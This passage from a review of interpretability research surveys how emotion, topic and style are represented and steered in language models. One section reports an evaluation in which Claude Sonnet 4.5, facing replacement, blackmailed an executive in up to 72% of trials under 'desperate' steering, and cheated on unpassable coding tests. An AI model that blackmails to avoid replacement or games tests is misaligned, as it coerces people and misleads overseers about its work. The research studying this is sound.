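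Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that researchers should focus on the residual stream, because changing the model's answer essentially requires rewriting the stream in the later layers. But this would also be true for arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the stream has a special role in emotion.

In their probing experiments, the three locations were almost impossible to tell apart. These are the accuracies for six emotions from crowd-enVENT in Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 17%:

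| Probe on | Block 1 | Block 5 | Block 9 | Block 13 | Block 17 | Block 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 27% | 68% | 76% | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| MLP output | 26% | 66% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Residual stream | 29% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

The similarity is expected because heads and MLP layers both take the residual stream as input, and an attribute that is easy to read in the input is often easy to read in the output too. An accuracy of 83% on an attention output in the last block is therefore compatible with Tak and colleagues' finding that attention there has almost no influence on the answer.

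Part of the accuracy came from words that name the emotion. In a version of crowd-enVENT with these words masked, the best accuracy for the residual stream fell from 82% to 75%.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also offer an explanation for why Di Palma and colleagues found emotion in the earliest layers and Tak and colleagues found it in the middle. Di Palma and colleagues gave the model the text without asking about its emotion. With no question in the prompt, the last-token probe for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 57% accuracy in block 4 on the same Twitter messages, then declined slightly. When the prompt first asked which emotion the text expresses, accuracy kept rising to 81% in block 26. Without the question, the model only has to continue the message, which doesn't particularly need the emotion to be kept at the last token.

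One of their controls complicates this explanation. To check whether prompt length mattered, they wrote a longer instruction that also asked for the emotion. With this instruction, accuracy peaked at 58% and then declined, almost as if the prompt had contained no question. The wording of a prompt can therefore change the profile even when the task stays the same.

### Emotion circuits for generated text

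In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model expresses emotion. They note that earlier work, including that of Tak and colleagues, examined how models recognize it. Their main model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which has 28 layers.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, all described without emotion words. In one, a person submits a weekly report, and the manager either praises it, acknowledges it or asks for a new version. The model had to respond to each of the 480 events in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, following instructions such as "Always reply in anger". GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply had the right tone, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand.

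They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions to remove what the six prompts have in common. They then averaged the results across events for each emotion to get a direction v in every layer, once after the attention output and once after the MLP output. In a plot of the original activations, the emotions formed clusters from layer 9 onwards. With the shared content removed, a probe separated them perfectly as early as layer 0. This is much earlier than in the recognition experiments, but here the prompt names the emotion, so an attention head only has to copy it.

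Next they looked for the neurons and heads that write along these directions. In the notation used earlier for MLP layers, neuron j has an activation gⱼ and adds gⱼwⱼ to the stream, where wⱼ is its column of W₂. Its contribution to the emotion is

cⱼ = gⱼ (wⱼ · v)

A neuron's contribution is its activation times wⱼ · v, so a neuron with an activation of 3 and wⱼ · v = 0.5 contributes 1.5. Wang and colleagues averaged each neuron's contribution over all successful replies and ranked the neurons in each layer by that average. They ranked the attention heads by setting one at a time to zero and measuring how far the residual stream moved along v directly after that layer's attention output.

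They tested the ranking by removing the top units in every layer at once and summing the changes along v across layers. Removing two to four neurons per layer caused a steep drop, and removing up to 128 caused little further change. The pattern for heads was similar, and removing random units had almost no effect. They also left out the instruction and added the typical activation difference for an emotion to the top units. This moved the residual stream towards that emotion, and a few units per layer again produced most of the effect.

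Finally, they combined the units into one circuit per emotion. They first measured how strongly a small push in each attention or MLP layer moved the final activation towards the emotion. They then assigned more units to the layers with more influence, with a minimum number for every layer. Each circuit had 560 units, an average of ten in each of the 28 attention and 28 MLP layers. On 480 new events, adding the activation differences to these units produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, without any instruction. Plain steering, which added the directions to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20, succeeded in 91.22%.

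### Scoring units on the direction that selected them

The ablation results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Wang and colleagues used the same measure, effect on the direction v, both to choose the units and to judge their importance. If five neurons contribute 5, 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 to a direction, for a total of 8, removing the top neuron leaves 3, removing the top two leaves 1, and removing the top three leaves 0. Removing one neuron at random lowers the total by only 1.6 on average. Ranking neurons by contribution is enough to produce the steep drop, the plateau and the gap to random units, so all three would appear even if the direction had no meaning.

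The stream after attention is x′ = x + Σₕ headₕ, so setting one head to zero changes x′ · v, the projection onto the emotion direction, by exactly −headₕ · v. Ablating a head is therefore just another way to calculate its direct contribution. A better control would have applied the whole procedure to an unrelated direction, such as one for topic, and checked whether removing the units it identified left the emotion of the replies unchanged.

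The test on generated text avoids this circularity, because GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. It shows that the selected units are sufficient to make this model express an emotion, but not that the model normally relies on them. Other units might also work as well, because the random controls were tested only for movement along v, not for their effect on the replies. The new events came from the same procedure as the originals, so they are a limited test of whether the circuits work on other kinds of text.

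Most of the circuit's advantage over plain steering came from surprise, which the circuit produced in 100% of replies and steering in only 68%. Steering averaged 96% for the other five emotions. The two methods also intervened in different layers and with different strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing individual units. Asking the model for the emotion worked in 99% of cases.

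### Shared heads and separate neurons

Wang and colleagues found that the circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). They interpret this to mean that MLP layers contain separate parts for each emotion, while attention heads provide shared routes.

The difference could largely be due to the number of units to choose from. Llama 3.2 3B has 24 heads in each layer but 8,192 neurons. Two random selections of ten heads from the same layer would share about 10 × 10/24 ≈ 4.2 heads. That is an overlap of 0.42 when divided by ten, or 0.26 when divided by the number of distinct heads in the two selections. Two random selections of ten neurons would share about 0.01 neurons, an overlap of 0.001. These figures give only a rough scale, since the real circuits did not take exactly ten units from every layer. The head overlap is slightly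 to moderately above chance, while the neuron overlap, though small, is many times higher than chance.

Emotion neurons may also be specific to a dataset. Maheswaran and Desarkar used a different method to look for neurons that respond to particular emotions in recognition tasks. They found roughly 100 to 300 per layer in each dataset, but only 10 to 20 were shared by all the datasets. Without an instruction to identify the emotion, fewer than 10 were shared. Some of the shared neurons might therefore respond to the instruction rather than to the emotion.

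### Weaker control in a second model

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The percentages in the table are replies that expressed the intended emotion:

| Emotion | Llama: steering | Llama: circuit | Qwen: instruction | Qwen: steering | Qwen: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 96.0 | 100 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
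| Happiness | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 96.9 | 100 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 67.7 | 100 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 93.8 | 100 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100 |
| Average | 91.2 | 99.7 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

Plain steering failed almost completely for the four negative emotions, but Qwen expressed anger in 96% of replies when instructed to. Its safety training therefore does not prevent it from sounding angry, though Wang and colleagues think the training probably makes it harder to steer toward these emotions. The steering directions may instead have been too weak, or may have missed part of what the instruction changes in the model.

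The circuit did better than steering only after the researchers doubled the size of the added differences, and it still did much worse than the plain instruction. Its effect also depended on the event. The circuit produced anger in 39% of replies to bad outcomes and 8% of replies to good ones, and sadness in 96% and 32%, respectively. So in Qwen, the circuits do not control emotion independently of context, although Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as context-agnostic.

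The ablation results also differed. For anger, removing 2 neurons per layer lowered the score by 100, removing 128 lowered it by 657, and removing 512 lowered it by 837, with no plateau. Removing one random head per layer lowered the score by 129, more than the average of 107 for the top-ranked heads. The top-ranked heads had a clearly larger effect only when the researchers removed several per layer. Zeroing any one head per layer seems to disturb Qwen enough to change the score. There is little evidence that a few specific heads are decisive for emotion in this model.

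### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The largest study of emotion directions covered only the residual stream. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

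The vector for each emotion comes from averaging the residual stream over each story about that emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. These story averages are then averaged together, and the mean over all emotions is subtracted. To reduce unrelated influences, the method also removes the main directions of variation found when the model runs on emotionally neutral text. Most of the results use vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model.

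The vectors also responded to implied emotions. For example, the vector for "sad" was active when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning. However, this could partly be due to vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. It used new stories because Anthropic had not released its originals. Averages of the static vectors could also identify a story's emotion, even when the topic was new and the story was not allowed to name the emotion. A story about a desperate man may not contain the word "desperate", but it contains words such as "arrest" that often occur near it. Success on such stories is therefore not enough to show that a model represents more than associations between words.

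Some of the evidence from Claude is harder to explain this way. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more, and changed only the dose. The vector for "terrified" was more active in later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

### Word meaning in early layers and context in later ones

The Tylenol example also shows how the vectors change with depth. At the digit that differs between the two prompts, early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. The difference grew in later layers, as the model combined the dose with the rest of the message. It was particularly large at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

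Another prompt described a marriage as going either badly or well, then continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. The vector for "happy" differed mainly at the word "hard" or "good" in early layers, but in later layers the difference persisted through the description of the party. Similarly, "feeling" and "not feeling" a positive emotion looked alike at the emotion word in early layers, but the negated version dropped to almost zero by the late layers. This resembles what Tigges and colleagues saw with "You never fail" in GPT-2 small.

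Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers represent the emotional tone of individual words, while layers from the middle onwards increasingly represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write. This result covers both recognizing and expressing emotion. To separate the two, they took eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, and measured the emotion vectors at the end of the message, at the colon after "Assistant", and during the reply. Values in the reply correlated more strongly with those at the colon (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). By the colon, the model seems to have shifted from representing the user's emotion to representing the tone of its own answer.

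The same direction can serve both to recognise and to express an emotion. In dialogues, the direction for the user's emotion during the user's turn was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The other speaker's emotion had a separate direction, nearly perpendicular to the first. This was also true of dialogues between two people with neutral labels. So in Claude the main distinction is between the current speaker and the other one, rather than between recognising and expressing or between user and assistant.

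The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that a probe could read even while a character talks about something else. A probe trained on 15 emotions reached 39% to 83% accuracy on held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, against 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, so the high accuracy probably came from peculiarities of the training dialogues. The researchers suggest that, instead of keeping a lasting state, the model may look up a character's emotion through attention when it becomes relevant.

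### Effects of steering beyond tone

Steering with the emotion vectors changed what Claude did as well as how it sounded. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to calculate a chess-style Elo score for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly (0.85) with how well that vector had predicted the model's preferences without steering.

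They also tested the vectors in a scenario where the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of the residual stream vector, raised this to 72%. Subtracting the same amount, or adding "calm", reduced it to 0%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative.

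In another test, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could satisfy. It cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and in about 70% when they added it. In one example of cheating with added desperation, the model's written reasoning was calm and methodical. Subtracting "calm" also led to cheating, but there the text was full of capital letters and exclamations. An emotion direction can therefore affect a model's decisions without the model expressing that emotion, and judging only the tone of the output, as Wang and colleagues did, would miss this effect.

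## Neuron, weight and feature studies of style and topic

Researchers have used patching less to study topic and style than to study sentiment and emotion. Most of the work on topic and style examines a model's weights, its individual neurons, or features that a second network extracts from its activations. Each study searched only one kind of component, so no single study can show whether heads or MLP layers matter more. There is also some mathematical theory about where topic information should end up.

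### A theory of topic in a one-layer model

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, analysed a transformer with a single attention layer that learns from artificial text generated by a topic model. In their version, each topic has its own list of words, and no word belongs to two topics. The topic model generates each document by first picking a few topics at random. For every word, it then picks one of those topics and a word from that topic's list, so word order carries no information.

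Li and colleagues studied a transformer with no MLP layer and no residual connection. It learns as BERT does, by predicting hidden words from the visible ones, so it has to infer a document's topics and favour words that belong to them. The researchers worked out the best solution in two extreme cases, training only the attention layer and training only the embeddings.

Suppose each document is about one of two topics, animals ("frog", "toad") or composers ("Mozart", "Schubert"). In a long document about animals, half the words are "frog" and half are "toad". The right prediction for a hidden word is therefore a probability of ½ each for "frog" and "toad", and 0 for "Mozart" and "Schubert".

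In the first case, the embeddings are fixed, and each word has a dimension of its own: "frog" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "toad" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Nothing in these vectors shows that frogs and toads have anything in common. The attention weights start out almost equal, so the head averages the visible words, which gives (½, ½, 0, 0) for the long document. It then multiplies this average by its value matrix. If training also slightly penalises large weights, the best matrix, leaving aside the effect of the hidden positions, has the rows

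(½, ½, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0, 0), (0, 0, ½, ½), (0, 0, ½, ½)

Each word raises the scores of only the two words in its own topic. A matrix that leaves the average unchanged would predict the long document equally well, but its squared weights add up to 4 instead of 2, so the penalty rules it out. The two matrices differ on short documents. After "frog frog frog", the first gives "frog" and "toad" ½ each, while the second predicts only "frog".

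When Li and colleagues trained all the matrices together from values near zero, the value matrix grew during the first 400 steps, and the matrices that determine the attention weights grew mainly after that. They also proved that, once the value matrix has this block pattern, the best attention weights are higher, on average, between words of the same topic. The proof assumes a very large number of topics and at least about ten words in each, so it does not cover the four-word example.

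In the second case, attention stays uniform, the value matrix has no effect, and training changes only the embeddings. The prediction depends on the dot products between embeddings. One solution gives "frog" and "toad" the vector (0.71, 0) and the two composers (0, 0.71). The dot product is then about ½ within a topic and 0 between topics, and the predictions are the same as before. However, the theorem fixes only the average dot product over a topic's words, including each word's product with itself. Embeddings that give every word its own dimension also satisfy it, although "frog" is then no closer to "toad" than to "Mozart".

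In both cases, the partly trained model did almost as well as one in which every part was trained. So even in a model this small, topic can be encoded in different components, depending on which parts training can change.

Li and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in five models pretrained on real text: BERT, ALBERT, BART, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. They fitted a topic model with 100 topics to Wikipedia articles, kept the most typical words of each topic, and assigned each word to a single topic. Attention between different words of the same topic was 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong as attention between words of different topics in four of the models, and about twice as strong in ELECTRA. The embeddings of same-topic words were also more similar, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 in BERT and 6 to 8 in ELECTRA. In a copy of BERT with random weights, all these ratios were almost exactly 1.

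The embedding ratios are hard to compare between models because they depend on how similar unrelated words are. Average similarities of 0.55 and 0.50 give a ratio of 1.1, while 0.06 and 0.01 give a ratio of 6, although the difference is 0.05 both times. The test confirms that both embeddings and attention are related to topic. It cannot show what MLP layers contribute, because the theory doesn't include them and the researchers did not examine them in the real models.

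### How GPT-2 Small can register topic in its first layer

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found close to uniform attention in a real language model. Six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small spread their attention widely over the preceding text. How much attention a word receives depends mostly on how far back it is and only weakly on which word it is.

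For such a head, the attention weight on position j is approximately

aⱼ = pⱼ c(xⱼ) / D, with D = Σₖ pₖ c(xₖ)

where pⱼ depends on position and c(xⱼ) on the word. Normally, D makes attention hard to analyse, because changing one word changes the weights of all the others. But in these heads D is an average over many words, and such averages vary little. Gibson therefore treats D as a constant and estimates it from a single ordinary text. What a head copies from a given word is then nearly the same in every text, apart from the weight pⱼ.

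This lets the model register what kind of text it is reading in four steps:

1. Each word in the vocabulary has a roughly fixed vector that the six heads copy from it.
2. At every position, the heads add up a weighted average of these vectors over the text so far.
3. The input weights of an MLP neuron turn this average into a single number, Σⱼ pⱼ s(xⱼ), where s(x) is the neuron's fixed score for the word x.
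4. If its total input is high enough, the neuron becomes active and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

Neuron 704, for example, distinguishes British from American English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "London" have high scores, and "color", "center" and "mom" have low ones. Suppose the score is 8 for "favour", 6 for "London", −8 for "color" and 0 for everything else, and that each of the last 100 words has a weight of 0.01. The weighted sum for a text with one "favour" and one "London" is then 0.14. Replacing "favour" with "color" lowers it to −0.02.

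When testing the approximation, Gibson put "the" where the neuron's input was measured, so any difference between texts had to come from the words before it. After the first block, the vector at even a neutral word like "the" can therefore contain information about the whole passage.

Step 3 is the same calculation that a linear probe performs on averaged embeddings, which helps explain why probes can read some attributes so early. Like those probes, step 3 largely ignores word order. The shared calculation also means that the heads' combined output already contains the topic in a form a linear probe could read. The neuron mainly adds a threshold, which turns a gradual tendency into something closer to a yes-or-no signal.

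Gibson calculated the scores from the model's weights and found more than 100 neurons with at least 20 words scoring above 5 or below −5. Some respond to topics such as astronomy (neuron 508) or religion (1710), and another responds to program code (1498). Neuron 760 favours words like "kinda", "weird" and "anyway", which is closer to style than topic. Because the method uses the weights, it can find neurons that were inactive on the text used to estimate D, such as neuron 704.

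Over 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution to these neurons. It was less reliable for texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of", and it consistently underestimated the contribution for the Bible.

The labels are less certain than the calculation. The language model DeepSeek R1 assigned them from each neuron's 50 highest-scoring words, with instructions to leave out neurons whose words did not look meaningful, so the published list looks more coherent than the full set would. Gibson did not ablate the neurons to test whether later layers use them. The analysis does not extend to models that encode position by rotating the vectors used to compute attention, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, because a head in these models may favour different words at different distances.

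A study of attention outputs, described further below, also links head 9 of GPT-2 Small's first layer, one of Gibson's six, with tracking context over long distances.

### Style neurons in Llama 3

Gibson's neurons are in the first layer, but Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, found most of their style neurons in the last few layers of Llama 3 8B. When they asked the model to make polite sentences impolite, it returned 34% of them unchanged, and they hoped to get more thorough rewrites by switching off neurons associated with the original style.

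They used six pairs of styles, including formal and informal, polite and impolite, and Shakespearean and modern English. For each pair, they ran texts in both styles through the model and listed the 500 to 10,000 neurons with the highest activations for each style. They then removed every neuron that appeared on both lists. This step mattered because an existing method, designed to find neurons for particular languages, had selected almost the same neurons for both styles, with an overlap of nearly 95% for the Democratic and Republican styles. Removing shared neurons improved the rewrites in 11 of 12 directions.

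The table gives the percentage of rewrites that a classifier assigned to the requested style, depending on which neurons the researchers set to zero:

| Neurons switched off | Informal to formal | Formal to informal | Impolite to polite | Polite to impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 11.2 | 79.5 | 14.8 |
| Original style | 80.5 | 13.6 | 80.1 | 19.4 |
| Requested style | 76.3 | 8.5 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
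| Both | 78.4 | 9.3 | 73.5 | 10.4 |

Switching off neurons for the original style helped, while switching off those for the requested style hurt. The two groups contain the same number of neurons, so general damage to the model cannot easily explain the opposite effects. But the gains are small. For informal to formal, the improvement is fewer than 3 of 500 sentences. The researchers report no control with random neurons, and damage could explain part of the larger losses. The text's perplexity (how improbable it is under GPT-2) rose by 10% to 21% with the original style's neurons off and by 21% to 29% with the requested style's neurons off.

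The full method also changes how the model chooses each word, to restore fluency. It turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is more polite but changes who opens the window.

The evidence that style neurons are concentrated in late layers is weaker than the evidence that they affect style. Lai and colleagues counted the neurons they had selected for formality and toxicity in each layer. They ranked neurons by raw activation, so if activations are generally larger in late layers, those layers will supply most of the neurons for any attribute. They also switched off neurons in all layers at once, which does not test whether the late ones matter most.

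Early and late style neurons could also have different functions. A first-layer neuron can detect that the text so far is informal, while a last-layer neuron can influence little besides the next word. If so, neurons active on formal text in the last layers would mostly raise the scores of formal words. The genre probes described earlier also did better in deeper layers, but they read the residual stream, which accumulates the output of earlier layers.

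Lai and colleagues searched only MLP layers, reasoning that these contain two thirds of a model's parameters and that switching off their neurons can strongly affect the output. They therefore could not have found attention heads for style, which appear in the steering experiments in the next section.

### Neurons that respond to Melville

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) also looked for style in late MLP layers, using the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. Enkhbayar compared Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with a GPT-4 imitation of similar length, splitting both texts into chunks, averaging each neuron's activation over each chunk, and testing whether the averages differed between the texts. Of the 32,768 neurons in layers 16 to 23, 27,122 differed at p < 0.05.

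That is 83% of them, compared with about 1,640 expected by chance. A pass rate this high suggests that the test is too easy. With about 150 chunks per text, a difference of only 0.22 standard deviations is enough to pass. The methods section describes a much stricter threshold of about 10⁻⁸, which corrects for testing so many neurons, but the reported count does not use it. At least 853 neurons would have met the stricter threshold if the study's table of effect sizes is right, but the table gives a maximum effect of 3.12, while the text gives 1.4.

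The reported number of chunks also doesn't match the paper's description of how they were made. According to the paper, each chunk has 512 tokens and shares 128 with the next. A story of 14,000 words would then give about 50 chunks, not the 156 reported. A count of 156 would make sense if a new chunk began every 128 tokens, but then neighbouring chunks would share three quarters of their text. The test treats chunks as independent, so this much overlap would make the p-values far too small.

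Even a correct test could not show that the neurons respond to style, because the two texts differ in other ways, including how familiar they are to the model. When Enkhbayar gave GPT-2 Medium the opening of the story, the unmodified model produced the phrase "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men", which is Melville's wording. The story was evidently in the model's training data, so some neurons may respond to memorised text.

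The claim that style is in the late layers has little support either. Enkhbayar writes that layers 0 to 15 showed minimal discrimination, but gives figures only for layers 16 to 23.

The most surprising result came from ablation. Enkhbayar set some of the most discriminating neurons in layer 21 to zero while the model continued sentences from the story. Style was measured by a score that combined short words, sentence length and commas:

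| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | no effect |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

With 50 neurons removed, the score rose from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary text can interfere with writing it. The experiment is weak evidence for this. Removing neurons from several layers at once lowered the score by 2% to 21%, with no clear pattern. The model wrote only 250 tokens for each of three prompts, choosing words partly at random, and Enkhbayar did not compare the results with removing random neurons. The conclusion is still possible in principle, and earlier sections described components that predict an attribute without helping to produce it.

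The score may be the main problem, as Enkhbayar partly acknowledges. Long sentences with short words and many commas are not necessarily good prose, and a damaged model might write them too. In a separate experiment, multiplying the activity of the literary neurons by 2.5 also made sentences longer, words shorter and commas 37% more frequent. If strengthening and removing such neurons can both raise these measures, they are weak evidence of what the neurons do.

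### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are convenient to study because they are part of the model, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder offers another way to divide up activations. It is a separate network that takes an activation x from the model, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

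x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets low values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions from a large set.

For example, an autoencoder for activations with two numbers might have three features: legal text (1, 0), recipes (0, 1) and formal style (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is twice the formal-style direction, so the autoencoder can describe it with that one feature instead of combining legal text and recipes. A model can have more features than dimensions in this way, as long as only a few are active at once.

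The features an autoencoder finds depend on how it was trained, and its reconstruction is never perfect. People or language models also have to interpret each feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

### Topic in the outputs of attention heads

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained autoencoders on every attention layer of GPT-2 Small, and on single layers of Gemma 2B and a small two-layer model. In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the autoencoder converted each activation of 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which 3 to 21 were active on average. The researchers judged about 80% of a sample of these features interpretable.

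Some features respond to a text's topic over long stretches. The clearest example is a feature in the second layer of the two-layer model that becomes active after words such as "dog", "canine" or "veterinary" and stays active for almost the rest of the text. The researchers found that one head contributes to this activation by attending to these words and copying information from them. When the feature is strongly active, pet-related words explain more than 90% of the variation in that head's contribution. The feature then directly raises the scores of further pet words.

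This is similar to Gibson's mechanism, except that a single head collects evidence about the topic from earlier words and affects the prediction directly, without a neuron at the end. The example also fits the theory, in which each word raises the scores of other words in its topic.

Other context features depend on several heads. For example, a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which" receives substantial contributions from three heads in the same layer, so a search for the single best head would miss part of it.

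Kissane and colleagues studied individual heads by training each autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, placed side by side. Each feature direction has one part per head, and the length of a part indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, they took the ten features with the largest share from that head and read examples to see whether the features were related.

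In the first four layers, most features responded to single words or short combinations, although some tracked context. The middle layers had more abstract features, such as ones that responded to phrases giving a reason. The last layer again had mostly grammatical features, along with a head that tracked context over long distances.

All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Kissane and colleagues therefore estimate that at least 90% of the heads (130 of 144) have several unrelated roles. They confirmed this for one of them, head 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Removing that head hurt the model's predictions more than removing any other head in its layer, both when the model had to copy a digit and when it had to complete a web address.

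The estimate of 90% depends on what counts as one role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the context and raise the scores of related words, but the contexts are unrelated to each other. The annotator counted this as several roles, but one could equally say that the head has one role, carrying the topic, whatever it is. Another eight heads had only one or two features that did not fit. If these count as having one role, the estimate falls to 85%.

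A head that carries sentiment in a film review may do something unrelated in other texts, so ablating the whole head tests all of its roles at once. A label such as "sentiment head" therefore usually describes only what the head does on one set of prompts.

### Reading topic from every token

Detecting a topic may not require an autoencoder. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built monitors that label the topic of each token in a conversation, so an operator could notice when, for instance, a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. They used the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 and seven topics: legal, financial, healthcare, customer service, human resources, general news and internal company documents. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the 10,000 training and test conversations, most of which covered more than one topic.

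The monitors read the residual stream in the last ten layers of each model. In most versions, a sparse autoencoder first converted each layer into 16,384 features, of which the monitor received 150. The baseline received the residual stream itself. For each type of input, Mallagundla and Patel trained three small networks, which could also use the tokens before the current one. The table gives their range of macro F1, on a scale of 0 to 100:

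| Input to the monitor | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Size of monitor for 4B (million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with the highest total activity | 94.3–96.2 | 87.4–92.4 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Features that differ most between topics | 95.7–96.4 | 95.0–96.4 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Each token's 150 strongest features | 94.0–97.3 | 92.4–97.1 | 14.9–42.5 |
| Residual stream, no autoencoder | 95.9–96.7 | 94.9–97.5 | 7.6–20.7 |

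The baseline was about as accurate as the best selection of features, and it gave the best single result for the 4B model. The autoencoder's advantage was a smaller monitor, provided the same features were used for every token. Mallagundla and Patel review earlier comparisons of autoencoder features with raw activations, which had mixed results. In this study, at least, topic was easy to read from the residual stream without separating the stream into features.

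The monitors also worked on text that Gemma wrote, although they were trained on text written by another model. With features chosen by topic or separately for each token, they assigned 90% to 98% of Gemma's tokens to a topic the user had asked about. This is somewhat expected, because the model computes a token's vector the same way whether it reads the token or has just generated it.

Mallagundla and Patel did not test a monitor that uses only the words, which might do nearly as well because their topics have distinctive vocabularies. They also give no information about layers before the last ten.

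The same information seems to be repeated across those layers. The researchers zeroed one layer's input to the monitor and measured how much the overlap between the predicted and true topic passages fell. With the raw residual stream, five of the six monitors lost less than 5 percentage points without their most important layer, and the sixth lost 11. In the 4B model, one monitor that used the most active features lost 32.5 points without layer 29, but the same kind of monitor lost at most 1.2 points without any one layer when it used features chosen for differing between topics. The first monitor's apparent dependence on layer 29 came from how its features were selected.

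## Steering experiments that compare components

In several studies, researchers have steered a model at its attention heads, its MLP layers and its residual stream to see where an attribute is easiest to control. Some also infer that a component produces the style of a text if adding a direction there changes the style more cleanly than adding it elsewhere.

There are two reasons to doubt this inference. Steering at a component shows that later layers respond to a change there, but they might respond even if the model never normally writes the attribute at that component. Also, an edit to a few heads may damage a text less because it is a smaller edit.

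### Three heads for six personas

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared several places to steer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). It used six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (expecting to fail and blaming circumstances). Humour and passion are the closest to style, and the first three are mainly behaviours.

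For each trait, the researchers used five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for neutral behaviour. The model answered 20 questions under every prompt, and they averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer. They used the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of prompt as a direction, which they could compute for the residual stream, the output of an attention or MLP layer, or a single head.

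GPT-4.1-mini then gave steered answers to new questions separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The coherence score matters because steering can ruin a text without weakening the trait. In one example, Qwen was instructed to be humorous while explaining how to recycle household items. Without steering, its answer scored 88 for humour and 78 for coherence. With 1.5 times the humour direction added to the residual stream, it scored 87 for humour and 11 for coherence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed even at steering strengths where coherence had collapsed.

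Izawa and colleagues tracked each direction through the residual stream to find where the traits arise. Each direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed much the same. A sharp turn means a layer adds something large compared with the difference built up so far. For example, if the difference is (2, 0) and the layer adds (0, 6), the result is (2, 6), which points mostly in the new direction. Average activations on ordinary questions showed no such turn in Llama and only a weak one in Qwen.

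They then calculated how much each head in that layer contributes. If dₕ is the difference in means of one head's output, and d is that of the whole attention layer, the head's contribution score is

sₕ = dₕ · d

Suppose a layer has three heads with differences of (3, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). These add up to d = (3, 0), so the heads' scores are 9, 3 and −3. The third head's score is negative because its difference partly cancels the sum of the other two.

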